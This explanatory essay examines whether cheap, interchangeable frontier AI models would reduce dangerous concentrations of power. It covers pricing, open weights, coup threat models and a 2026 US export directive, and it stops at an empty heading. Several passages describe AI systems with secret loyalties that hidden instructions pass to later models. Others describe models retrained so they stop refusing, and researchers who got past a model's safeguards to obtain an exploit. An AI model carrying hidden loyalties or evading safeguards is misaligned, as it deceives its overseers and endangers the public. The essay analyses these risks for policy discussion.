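# Would commoditized frontier AI models reduce dangerous concentrations of power?

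## The question and the argument behind it

Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models, become commoditized when buyers find them interchangeable, so that their developers compete mainly on price. A handful of companies make frontier models today, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China. These companies can decide who uses their best models, for what, and at what price. Many people fear that this control, or a government's control over the companies, could grow into a dangerous concentration of power. Many also hope that cheap, interchangeable models would prevent it.

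The hope grew stronger after Christmas Day 2024, when the little-known company DeepSeek released a strong model that anyone could download and run. About a month later, Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, briefly lost more than half a trillion dollars in market value. *How to Think About Open Weight Models* (2026), by the analyst firm RedMonk, dates the start of the real race between downloadable and closed models to that release.

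### One request through the supply chain

Suppose an Airbnb guest wants to move a reservation by two days. The guest writes to the company's automated customer service agent, which replies in a chat window within seconds and offers buttons for changing or cancelling the booking. That reply depends on companies on three continents.

AI models run on processors that carry out many calculations at once, mainly graphics processing units (GPUs). The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* cites estimates that Nvidia has over 80% of the market for GPUs used in AI. Nvidia designs these chips but has other companies manufacture them, mostly the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), whose leadership said in 2024 that 99% of the world's AI chips relied on its technology. TSMC needs machines that print extremely fine circuit patterns with ultraviolet light, and only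 the Dutch company ASML has brought a sufficiently precise machine to market. The processor also needs fast memory beside it. The research group Epoch AI counts this high-bandwidth memory among the three critical components of an AI chip, along with advanced packaging and the silicon wafers that do the computing.

The finished chips go into a data centre, which supplies them with electricity, cooling and fast connections to one another. AI companies often rent this capacity from the hyperscalers, the few companies that own very large numbers of data centres. The three largest, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, together hold over 60% of the world cloud market, according to the OECD. Smaller firms such as CoreWeave rent out computing only for AI.

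The chips run a model that some developer had to make. Airbnb's agent used 13 models in 2025, including ones from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Brian Chesky, Airbnb's chief executive, told Fortune (2025) that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, which was "fast and cheap", and made little use of OpenAI's latest models in the live service. TechCentral.ie reported that Airbnb builds neither models nor large data centres of its own.

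Airbnb does build the application. Its software takes the guest's message, adds instructions and any booking details the task requires, sends everything to a model, and turns the output into a proposed change with a button to confirm it. Developers call this surrounding software a harness. Airbnb also controls distribution, which is how a product reaches its users, because the guest already has an account and a booking there. If Airbnb replaced one model with another, the guest might never notice.

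Each stage of this chain is called a layer. The layers are chips, cloud, models, applications and distribution, and data feeds several of them. For example, text from the internet is used to train the model, and the guest's booking history is used to write the reply. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, divide the chain slightly differently in *Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026). Their layers are computing power, infrastructure, data tools, models and applications.

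One company can work in several layers. Alibaba develops Qwen, rents out cloud computing and designs AI chips. Frost and colleagues found that the large listed American AI firms worked in two of the five layers on average in the early 2000s and in three to four by 2020–24. OpenAI and Anthropic make some of the best models but sell little in the chip and cloud layers, and they get much of their computing power through partnerships and investment deals. Amazon, for instance, has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, which named Amazon's cloud business its primary training partner.

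### Training and running a model

A modern AI model is a neural network, made up of simple processing units connected to one another. The strength of each connection is stored as a number, and these numbers are the model's weights, or parameters. Anyone who has the weights, a modest amount of software and enough chips can use the model.

Training sets the weights. In the first stage, pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes an error. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. In the second stage, post-training, developers refine the model with selected examples and with rewards for good outputs and penalties for bad ones, and teach it to refuse harmful requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, puts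 the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, puts the all-in cost of a new frontier model in the billions.

Running a trained model, called inference, normally leaves its weights unchanged. The chips combine the user's text with the weights to calculate an output. A single reply costs little, but the total grows with use, and hard problems have become more expensive to answer because many recent models produce long chains of intermediate reasoning first. Training and inference both need compute, the processing capacity of AI chips, but training requires a large outlay before the first sale. A company that gets finished weights for free avoids that outlay but still has to pay for inference.

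### Closed access, open weights and distillation

A developer that keeps a model closed holds the weights on servers that it or a cloud partner controls. People use the model through an app such as ChatGPT or connect their own software to it through an application programming interface (API). Some developers also let customers adapt a model without giving them the weights. Since every request passes through these servers, the developer can monitor use, block a customer, correct a fault for everyone at once, alter the answers or withdraw the model. Konwinski describes a policy under which Anthropic could quietly degrade some responses when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected.

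When a model has open weights, anyone can download, run and change its trained parameters. The developer can't recall the copies or see what people do with them. If a website deletes the file, other copies survive. Skilled users can retrain the model until it stops refusing harmful requests. Most modifications are benign and adapt the model to a language, a trade or a company's documents. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, counted more than 150,000 published derivatives of Qwen by August 2026, according to the updated text of *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025).

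Open weights give users less than open source does. Developers who publish weights usually withhold the training data and training code, so others can modify the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. Some also restrict use through a licence. A model that is free to download can still be expensive to run. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, an open-weight model released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at one byte each, the weights fill 2.8 terabytes, more than a hundred times the working memory of an ordinary laptop. Most users of such a model will therefore rent computing power from someone else.

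Companies decide with each new model whether to publish its weights. A developer can stop publishing weights, although it cannot take back those it has already released. OpenAI eventually published the weights of GPT-2 in 2019, kept GPT-3 closed in 2020, and in 2025 released open-weight models called gpt-oss alongside its closed ones. Meta published the weights of its Llama models for years but kept those of Muse Spark closed when it launched in 2026. Of the 96 models that RedMonk tracks, 51% are open in some way.

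Developers can also copy a closed model's capabilities without having its weights. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong "teacher" model and trains a "student" model on the answers. Companies do this with their own products, as Google does when it distils its small Gemma models from the larger Gemini. A competitor can do it through ordinary paid access, although many developers forbid this in their terms of service. Distillation can be cheap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from leading ones. Because the student needs a teacher, distillation cannot advance the frontier by itself, but it can help others catch up faster. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a statement the company published in July 2026 that large-scale distillation can bring Chinese developers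 to within a few months of the American frontier. RedMonk describes the American accusations against Chinese companies as unsubstantiated.

### The hopeful argument in five premises

Advocates of cheap and open models often move quickly from falling prices to a safer distribution of power. Several steps lie between the two. Written out, the argument has five premises:

1. Frontier models are becoming interchangeable. A buyer such as Airbnb can replace one developer's model with another's and lose little.
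2. Makers of an interchangeable product lose power. If one of them raises its price or turns a customer away, the customer goes to a rival.
3. That power does not reappear in a neighbouring layer held by few, such as chips, cloud or distribution.
4. The dangerous kinds of power over AI rest on exclusive possession of models. A group can use AI to dominate others only while those others lack a comparable model.
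5. Wide possession adds less danger than it removes. More people could then misuse a capable model, but the harm they would do is smaller than the harm that a few exclusive holders could have done.

If all five hold, commoditized frontier models would reduce dangerous concentrations of power.

Each premise can fail separately. Someone may agree that developers are losing their power over customers and still expect Nvidia or the hyperscalers to gain what the developers lose. A price war among developers also does not by itself stop a government from using a model against its own citizens. The argument applies to that danger only if such a government depends on having something its opponents lack. Someone who accepts all of this may still think commoditization would do more harm than good if the same models help a small group build a biological weapon.

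Models can also be interchangeable without being open. If three companies sold equally good models, each from its own servers, competition would push their prices down. But each company would still see its customers' requests, and all three could refuse to serve the same person, whether by choice or on a government's order. Open weights remove that control, including over dangerous users. Competition between sellers is enough to support the claim that developers lose market power, but the claims about exclusive possession and misuse depend on who holds the weights and has the chips to run them.

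### Who holds which view

The hopeful view has broad support among technology companies. In *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter of July 2026, Microsoft, Nvidia and more than 200 other signatories wrote that competition keeps the gains of AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands". *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, warns of an "overconcentration of power" if a few closed providers dominate American AI. Konwinski, who takes misuse seriously, wants a publicly and philanthropically funded research commons as a counterweight to the private laboratories.

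Others expect power to change hands without spreading. In *Will Open Source AI Shift Power from 'Big Tech'?*, Slater and Masiello (2023) thought that open models might become commodities while markets concentrated around the services that complement them. *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (Widder, Whittaker and West, 2024) concluded that openness alone does not reduce the concentration of power in AI. Raffi Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, which signed the July letter, argues in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (2026) that the harness is the new centre of power. In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) treats models as commodities already and expects power to pass from model developers to application companies and governments.

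Amodei fears proliferation more than the letter's signatories do. *Anthropic's lonely island* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign. Amodei worries that capable models could help attackers turn viruses into weapons much faster than anyone could organise a defence, and he wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. But he opposes a ban on open weights, and he fears misuse less than he fears an authoritarian government training the most powerful model in secret and sharing it only with its army and police.

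## What a commodity is, and whether frontier models are one

Wheat is a commodity because a miller who needs a particular grade pays the market price and does not care which farm grew it. Kannegieter (2025) wrote in *Taking AI Commoditization Seriously* that frontier models would be commodities once no company could create and keep a performance advantage. In March 2025, Kannegieter thought this had not yet happened.

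### Three tests

A product is a commodity when buyers can easily switch sellers, several independent sellers offer equivalent products, and the price is close to the cost of supply. The price stays close to that cost because a seller who charges much more loses customers to the others.

For a model developer, the cost of supply could mean the small cost of answering one more request or the far larger cost of developing the model. Competition between equivalent models pushes the price towards the cost of answering one more request, even if that price leaves nothing to pay for development.

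A product can be cheap, widely used or open without being a commodity. Tap water is cheap, nearly everyone uses it, and a regulated utility may charge little more than its costs, but a household can't switch sellers because only one company's pipes reach the house. Buyers of branded ibuprofen can switch to a generic that contains the same drug, yet the brand still sells for more. Anyone can download a published model, but if only two companies had enough chips to run it, most buyers would have only two sellers.

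### Switching

Customers can switch between models easily, which is one feature of a commodity. Airbnb used 13 models in 2025. Grogan argues that a customer can replace one developer's API with another's in an afternoon, whereas moving a company's stored data between clouds is slow and expensive.

Many of Anthropic's contracts also let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. In October 2026, Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year came from businesses that paid according to use. Anthropic has begun offering discounts to businesses that commit to minimum spending for several years. At the end of June, it had about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still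 to deliver, less than it had sold in the previous three months.

Customers do switch between developers. In April, Anthropic overtook OpenAI in business customers for the first time, according to data from Ramp, a company that handles business spending, cited in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Matt Rogers, the chief executive of one business customer, told Axios that the risk of companies switching to cheaper models was "existential and, frankly, escalating". In September, DeepSeek's new V4.1 Flash rose to first place on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many developers' models. Its use had grown by 172% in a week, according to Mills' *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier* (2026). OpenRouter's users chose a service that makes switching easy, so they probably switch more than most customers. Customers who rely on a developer's apps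 or stored data will find it harder to leave.

### Equivalents

Whether other sellers offer an equivalent model depends on how capable a model the buyer needs. *OpenAI突然宣布：GPT-5.6大幅降价，2折起售* (江, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes a chart that OpenAI published when it cut its prices in July 2026. The chart plotted cost per task against scores on an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, scored above 50 at about five cents per task. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 Max had similar scores, so a buyer who needed a model at Luna's level could choose among four developers in two countries. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 44 and cost less per task than most frontier models.

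Models can score similarly without being interchangeable, because an index averages many tasks and a buyer may care about only one. Opus 5 cost more per task than Luna on OpenAI's chart, and OpenAI also reported that Luna beat Anthropic's Fable 5 on a test of professional work at nearly 99% lower cost. Yet Anthropic's sales grew by almost half that quarter, when they should have collapsed if buyers had treated the models as equivalent.

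Fewer models are equivalent at the frontier. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), published on June 1, estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months in general capability since January. The average gap was 8 points on Epoch's index, slightly wider than in October 2025 and about as large as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart, so the four-month figure is best treated as rough. The lag can also differ for particular skills, such as hacking.

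During those months, a buyer who wants the best model has to choose among a few closed ones, and even these differ enough for customers to notice. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) links Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 to a period when its models compared poorly with its rivals'. He writes that people disliked several versions of Opus and that OpenAI's new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, was impressive. If he is right, customers found it easy to switch, but they did so because one product was better, a reason they would not have had in a commodity market.

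### Price and the cost of supply

Developers charge by the token, a short piece of text, and charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads. On July 30, OpenAI cut the price of Luna by 80% and that of Terra, its middle model, by 20%. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) notes that such cuts often come months after a launch, but these came after three weeks. Cheaper Chinese open-weight models had put OpenAI and Anthropic under pressure to justify their prices. Noqta (2026) lists DeepSeek V4, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 among the models undercutting closed ones on high-volume work.

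The next round began on September 21, when Elon Musk's xAI released Grok 4.7 and advertised it as good value. Mills reports that within 24 hours, new models from other developers had wiped out much of its price advantage. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22. According to *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic said the model matched its flagship, Fable 5.1, and cost about 40% less to run than the two-month-old Opus 5. Within hours, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna at no more than half the price of their predecessors. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, told Nolan that the price war was reducing both companies' ability to profit from AI, and that they were cutting the prices of their most expensive models too.

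Prices can fall a long way and still be well above cost. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) attributes the company's July price cuts to greater efficiency. The largest saving it quantifies is a 20% reduction in the cost of serving a model. Luna's price fell by 80%, the equivalent of a drop from 100 to 20. If its serving cost fell by 20% and the new price still covers it, that cost was originally at most 25, so the original price was at least four times the serving cost. This is only a rough estimate, because OpenAI may have made other savings that it did not quantify, or it may be selling Luna at a loss.

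Anthropic's accounts are better evidence. In the first half of 2026, its revenue was $16.28 billion and it spent $2.4 billion serving customers' tokens, according to Kahn. Customers paid nearly seven times what it cost to serve them, a gross margin of about 85%. Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* gives the same figure. At least until June, then, Anthropic's models failed the price test.

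A shortage of computing power may also be holding prices up. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the number of tokens the world can serve was growing three- to fourfold a year while demand was growing about tenfold. When demand exceeds supply, even sellers of identical goods can charge more than their costs.

### The price of last season's frontier

Whether models look like a commodity depends on whether one follows the price of a fixed level of capability or of the best model available. Suppose a software company wants a model to read 800,000 tokens of code and documents and write 200,000 tokens of changes. In July, OpenAI's flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, cost $5 per million tokens read and $30 per million written, so the job would have cost $4 for reading and $6 for writing, or $10 in all.

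About eleven weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol at $2 and $10. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) reports that it did better on benchmarks than GPT-5.6 Sol, although it was no longer the flagship. The same job now cost $3.60, so a buyer satisfied with July's best model could get a better one in September for 64% less.

A buyer who always chose the newest flagship saved nothing between April and July. OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 in April at $5 and $30, roughly double the price of GPT-5.4, according to Brave New Coin's *OpenAI Ships GPT-5.5 as Agentic AI Race Turns Into a Weekly Sprint*. This raised the price of the job from about $5 to $10, where it stayed when GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-5.5. An enhanced version, GPT-5.5 Pro, cost $30 and $180, or $60 for the job. In September the flagship was GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI reserved for the hardest work and priced higher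 than the mid-priced GPT-6 Sol.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Position in OpenAI's range | Price per million tokens, read / written | Price of the job | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | GPT-5.5 | Flagship | $5 / $30 | $10.00 | Brave New Coin |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Flagship | $5 / $30 | $10.00 | Noqta |
| September 22 | GPT-6 Sol | Middle | $2 / $10 | $3.60 | Franzen |
| Early July | GPT-5.6 Luna | Cheapest | $1 / $6 | $2.00 | Noqta |
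| July 30 | GPT-5.6 Luna | Cheapest | $0.20 / $1.20 | $0.40 | OpenAI |
| September 22 | GPT-6 Luna | Cheapest | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.18 | Franzen |

The comparison assumes that every model needs the same number of tokens, but a better model may need fewer, or may need more because it writes long chains of reasoning. OpenAI's own estimate avoids this problem because it counts the cost of a completed task. By that measure, Luna matched the frontier models of a year earlier at about 6% of their cost.

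All these prices are OpenAI's, and a single seller can cut its prices without its product becoming a commodity. But OpenAI's rivals were selling comparable models at the same time, and open-weight developers were only about four months behind. Once several sellers reach a given level of capability, none of them can charge much extra for it. By then the leading developers have released better models, which they can charge more for until the others catch up.

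Many buyers do not need the newest models. Martindale (2026), in *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold*, puts mid-tier models at 90% of flagship capability for one-sixth of the cost. That may be enough for a customer service agent that changes hotel bookings, but finding a flaw in a well-defended computer system or developing the next model may depend on the last 10%. The first premise of the hopeful argument, that frontier models are becoming interchangeable, is therefore true for work that earlier models can do but not, for now, for work that only the newest models can do.

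### Falling prices and large fixed costs

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, March 2026) makes a much stronger claim. It describes model developers as caught in a "commodity trap", in which open models drive prices down to the cost of running a model while developers still spend enormous sums on infrastructure, staff and training. Grogan noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was profitable at the time.

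Part of Grogan's case is that catching up has become cheap. Dario Amodei predicted in 2024 that training a frontier model would cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2025–26. DeepSeek then reported training its R1 model, which matched OpenAI's o1 at reasoning, for less than $6 million. Grogan treats this as refuting the idea that high training costs protect the leaders, but the two figures measure different things. Kannegieter notes that the $6 million covered only the chip time for the pre-training run, and that analysts put DeepSeek's total hardware spending at many hundreds of millions of dollars. GPT-5 is better evidence for Grogan's case. OpenAI trained it with less pre-training compute than GPT-4.5 and got more out of the smaller model through additional post-training. This suggests that developers can reach the frontier without spending more on pre-training, although they still have to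 pay for the other methods.

Anthropic's results since March contradict the claim about prices. Revenue more than doubled in the second quarter of 2026, from $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion, and the company made its first operating profit, according to Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*. Third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, twelve times the figure a year earlier. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price reductions and discounts cut revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. That is about 3% of what revenue would otherwise have been. The price war may not have had its full effect yet, because Opus 5.5 went on sale only eight days before the quarter ended.

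Lower prices can raise revenue if customers respond by using much more. Mills cites a report in which the trading firm Citadel Securities found that total spending on AI was rising as the price per token fell. Economists call this the Jevons paradox. It helps the industry as a whole, but a developer can still lose its customers to a cheaper rival.

Grogan was more accurate about fixed costs. Expensive suppliers hurt Anthropic more in the third quarter than cheap competitors did. It had an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter, and mainly blamed the high price of computing power bought at short notice. The loss also included $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations to charity. Without those charges, Anthropic would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion, but its margin excluding such items still fell from 19% to 15%.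 Sacra, which researches private companies, calculates that Anthropic earned $1.72 for every dollar it spent on compute and infrastructure, down from $2.08 in the second quarter.

Much of the money goes into developing future models. Kahn reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and development in the first half of the year, four times what it spent on serving customers. That figure is probably its entire research budget, including salaries, because Sacra's numbers imply a total computing bill of only about $8.9 billion for those months. A company that sold its existing models at a margin of 85% and developed nothing new would be extremely profitable for a short time, until its customers could get equivalent models elsewhere for a fraction of the price.

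OpenAI fits Grogan's description better. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites OpenAI's audited 2025 accounts, made public through the press, which show revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Nearly half of the costs were payments to Microsoft. A loss that large can come from heavy investment as well as from low prices, so it does not show that OpenAI sold its models at cost.

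Both companies are betting that demand for their newest models will keep growing. Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) puts Anthropic's spending commitments at $895.4 billion, with $70 billion due within twelve months. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would bring in $68 billion in revenue over that time. Most of its customers can leave at short notice, but 70% of the $630 billion in its seven largest computing deals is non-cancellable (Tully, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, 2026). Williams estimates that Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recover its committed spending, and sees a risk that demand for its products is already approaching saturation.

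Grogan expected a stock market listing to expose the weakness of these companies, because independent investors would set the price. But in October, before the listing, Tully reported an expected valuation for Anthropic of $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion, up from $380 billion in February. Investors could be wrong, and the price makes sense only if Anthropic can keep releasing models that others cannot yet match. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic plans to do this by using its AI to build better AI, and warns that it will lose to its rivals if it fails.

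## Which kinds of power over AI are dangerous

Power becomes dangerous when the people subject to it can't easily escape, challenge or reverse it. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's customers paid nearly seven times what it cost to serve them. Being able to charge that much is a form of power, but customers can refuse to pay, and a rival can undercut the price.

### Four kinds of power

Market power is a seller's ability to keep prices above cost without losing most of its customers. Buyers pay too much or go without, and the seller can use its profits to buy rivals or lobby politicians. Commoditization removes market power almost by definition.

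Gatekeeping is the ability to decide who may use a system, and on what terms. The developer of a closed model could cut off a newspaper, a foreign hospital or a competitor, even if it charged everyone else very little. It could also cut off a criminal trying to break into a bank's network, so gatekeeping can protect people as well as harm them.

A group has an exclusive capability when its AI gives it an ability that nobody else can match or counter. If only one group's AI could find the flaws in an army's software, the group might disable the forces that would otherwise stop it from seizing the state. The group could be a few executives, officials or officers, and it would not need to sell anything to do this.

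A government also has power over the firms and infrastructure in its territory. It can order a developer to block users or delay a release, and it can seize a data centre. Governments need some of this power to keep dangerous products off the market. The danger is that a government will use this power against its own citizens without effective limits from courts or legislators, or against foreigners, who cannot vote there.

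A developer's power as a gatekeeper can restrain a government's power. Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that the government retaliated by putting the company on a national security blacklist. Commoditization weakens a developer's power over all its customers, including those it has good reason to refuse. When models are interchangeable, such a refusal has less effect because the government can buy the same capability from a more willing developer.

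### The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which is the sum of the squares of all sellers' market shares. Squaring gives large sellers extra weight. With shares in per cent, a monopoly scores 100², or 10,000.

If four developers have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the market for AI models, the index is 40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 3,000. In their 2023 guidelines, the American authorities called any market above 1,800 highly concentrated. If open models then help new sellers enter until ten developers have 10% each, the index falls to 10 × 10² = 1,000.

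The index is only a rough guide even to market power. Two sellers with equal shares score 5,000, but if their models are interchangeable, they may still compete the price down to cost.

The index doesn't measure the other kinds of power. It stays at 1,000 if a government orders all ten developers to refuse the same person, and it is the same whether the ten companies are in ten countries or one. If an eleventh developer builds a far stronger model and keeps it for its own staff, its market share is zero, so it adds nothing to the index. Applying the formula to shares of compute would reveal some of this hidden power, but it would not show who gives the developers orders.

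### Three ways AI could help someone seize a state

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group could use AI to take over a country. Forethought is a research institute that studies AI strategy.

In a military coup, officers use troops to overthrow a government. In an executive coup, a head of state gradually removes the checks on their own power, as happened in Venezuela. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explains that military plotters mainly need to convince the rest of the armed forces that they have already won. A tenth of the military may be enough if the others don't know how many of them oppose the coup.

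People plotting to seize power still need help from many others, who can refuse to give it. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can ignore orders, and workers can strike. Forethought identifies three ways AI could weaken these checks: AI workforces loyal only to an institution's leaders, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to powerful capabilities. All three depend on AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025, and the first two also require governments or armies to deploy it. Giving everyone equally capable models would affect each of the three differently.

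A leader could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey only the leader. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country that feels threatened by a rival hurries to buy robot soldiers. Developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict, so in some situations the robots will carry out illegal orders. Davidson told AXRP that current American law might allow the military to program such robots simply to obey the president.

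Giving everyone equally capable models would not remove the danger of a leader replacing people who might refuse an order with machines that would obey. The leader's model only has to be good enough for the job, not better than everyone else's. An opposition party with the same model could get excellent legal and political advice, but it would not have an army.

Cheap models could even help governments concentrate power. Forethought points out that governments often have legal powers they don't fully use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, a leader could watch far more people and enforce minor laws selectively against opponents. If one developer refused to help, the government could turn to another, or download an open model and train it not to refuse.

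A secretly loyal AI system would appear to serve the institution that uses it while working for someone else. The head of an AI company, for example, could tell the AI systems that do its research to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. Each generation could then pass the loyalty to the next, until the military was using models that had it. A backdoor makes a model misbehave only when it receives certain rare inputs, but a secretly loyal system would look for ways to advance its real master's interests in any situation. Forethought judged in 2025 that inserting such a loyalty into a prominent model undetected would be very difficult, but expected it to become much easier once AI did most of the development work.

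Equally capable models would help against secret loyalties. Auditors might miss a hidden loyalty because the developer's AI is more capable than theirs, and equal models would remove that disadvantage. A government could also have one company's AI systems monitor another's, which works badly when one developer is far ahead.

Two models can perform equally well on every test a buyer runs and still serve different parties' interests. Open weights let outsiders inspect a model, but finding a hidden loyalty may also require the training data, which developers usually withhold. If everyone adopts the same free model, everyone is exposed to any loyalty hidden in it. A letter from Senator Cotton's office similarly warns that Chinese open-weight models may contain backdoors and that audits give only limited assurance.

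Exclusive access is the kind of power over AI that equally capable models would reduce most. A small group with exclusive access to superhuman AI could use it to hack an army's robots, design weapons and build them in secret, or outmanoeuvre its opponents in elections and courts. If the opponents had the same model, they could search the army's software for the same flaws and repair them, and get equally good strategic advice. Davidson told AXRP that would-be autocrats would gain a big strategic advantage if they could deny their opponents similarly powerful AI.

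"Equal models for everyone" is a demanding condition, however. It would have to include the models that developers use internally before release, and competition between the models on sale does not ensure that. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. Even a lag that short could matter if, as Forethought expects, a single project's AI one day contributes more intellectual work to military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade. Even with equal models, a group with far more compute could run many more copies.

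Some capabilities, such as weapons design, are dangerous in anyone's hands. Forethought recommends giving several trusted bodies, instead of the public, access to these. It also considers a coup a serious danger even when several companies have similarly capable AI, and a greater one when a single project is alone at the frontier.

### The directive of June 2026

A dispute between the US government and Anthropic in June 2026 shows how gatekeeping works. On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems.

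Three days later, the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, calls it the first export control to target specific AI models. The order came in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026).

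Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

In the letter, which Freifeld quotes from a copy seen by Reuters, Lutnick warned of an "unacceptable risk" that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain or use the models. The immediate trigger was a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) mentions reports that a call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and fears of Chinese access to Mythos had alarmed the administration. Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's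 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reports that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with the vulnerabilities.

Anthropic disputed both the evidence and the procedure. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said the letter gave no details of the security concern. The government had described one narrow technique, essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The flaws the model found were minor and already known. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all frontier model releases. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent process set out in law. A person close to the company told Freifeld that the government had helped test Fable 5 before its release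 and had approved it.

Many security experts supported Anthropic. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter that nearly 150 of them had signed by June 16. SC Media reports that the signatories called models of this class "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. According to Cybersecurity Dive, they also complained that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". These points are in some tension, because defenders lose little if other models can match the ones taken away. Both could be partly true if Fable and Mythos were somewhat better than the alternatives.

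Anthropic later tested the claim that the reported behaviour was not unusual. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that three less capable models found the same vulnerabilities: Anthropic's own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic also tested eight models on the exploit, and all of them could reproduce it. The company had an interest in this result, but it named the models. If the result is right, the reported behaviour gave the government little reason to withdraw Fable. The fear about Mythos is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic itself describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model.

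The government restored access in stages. On June 26, it let some "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, after almost three weeks. During that time, Anthropic trained an improved classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

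The government gained influence over Anthropic through the dispute. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and fix them, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls. He wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

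Competition between closed models offered users limited protection because the two rival developers had to deal with the same government. That same month, OpenAI restricted its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

### If an equal open-weight model had existed

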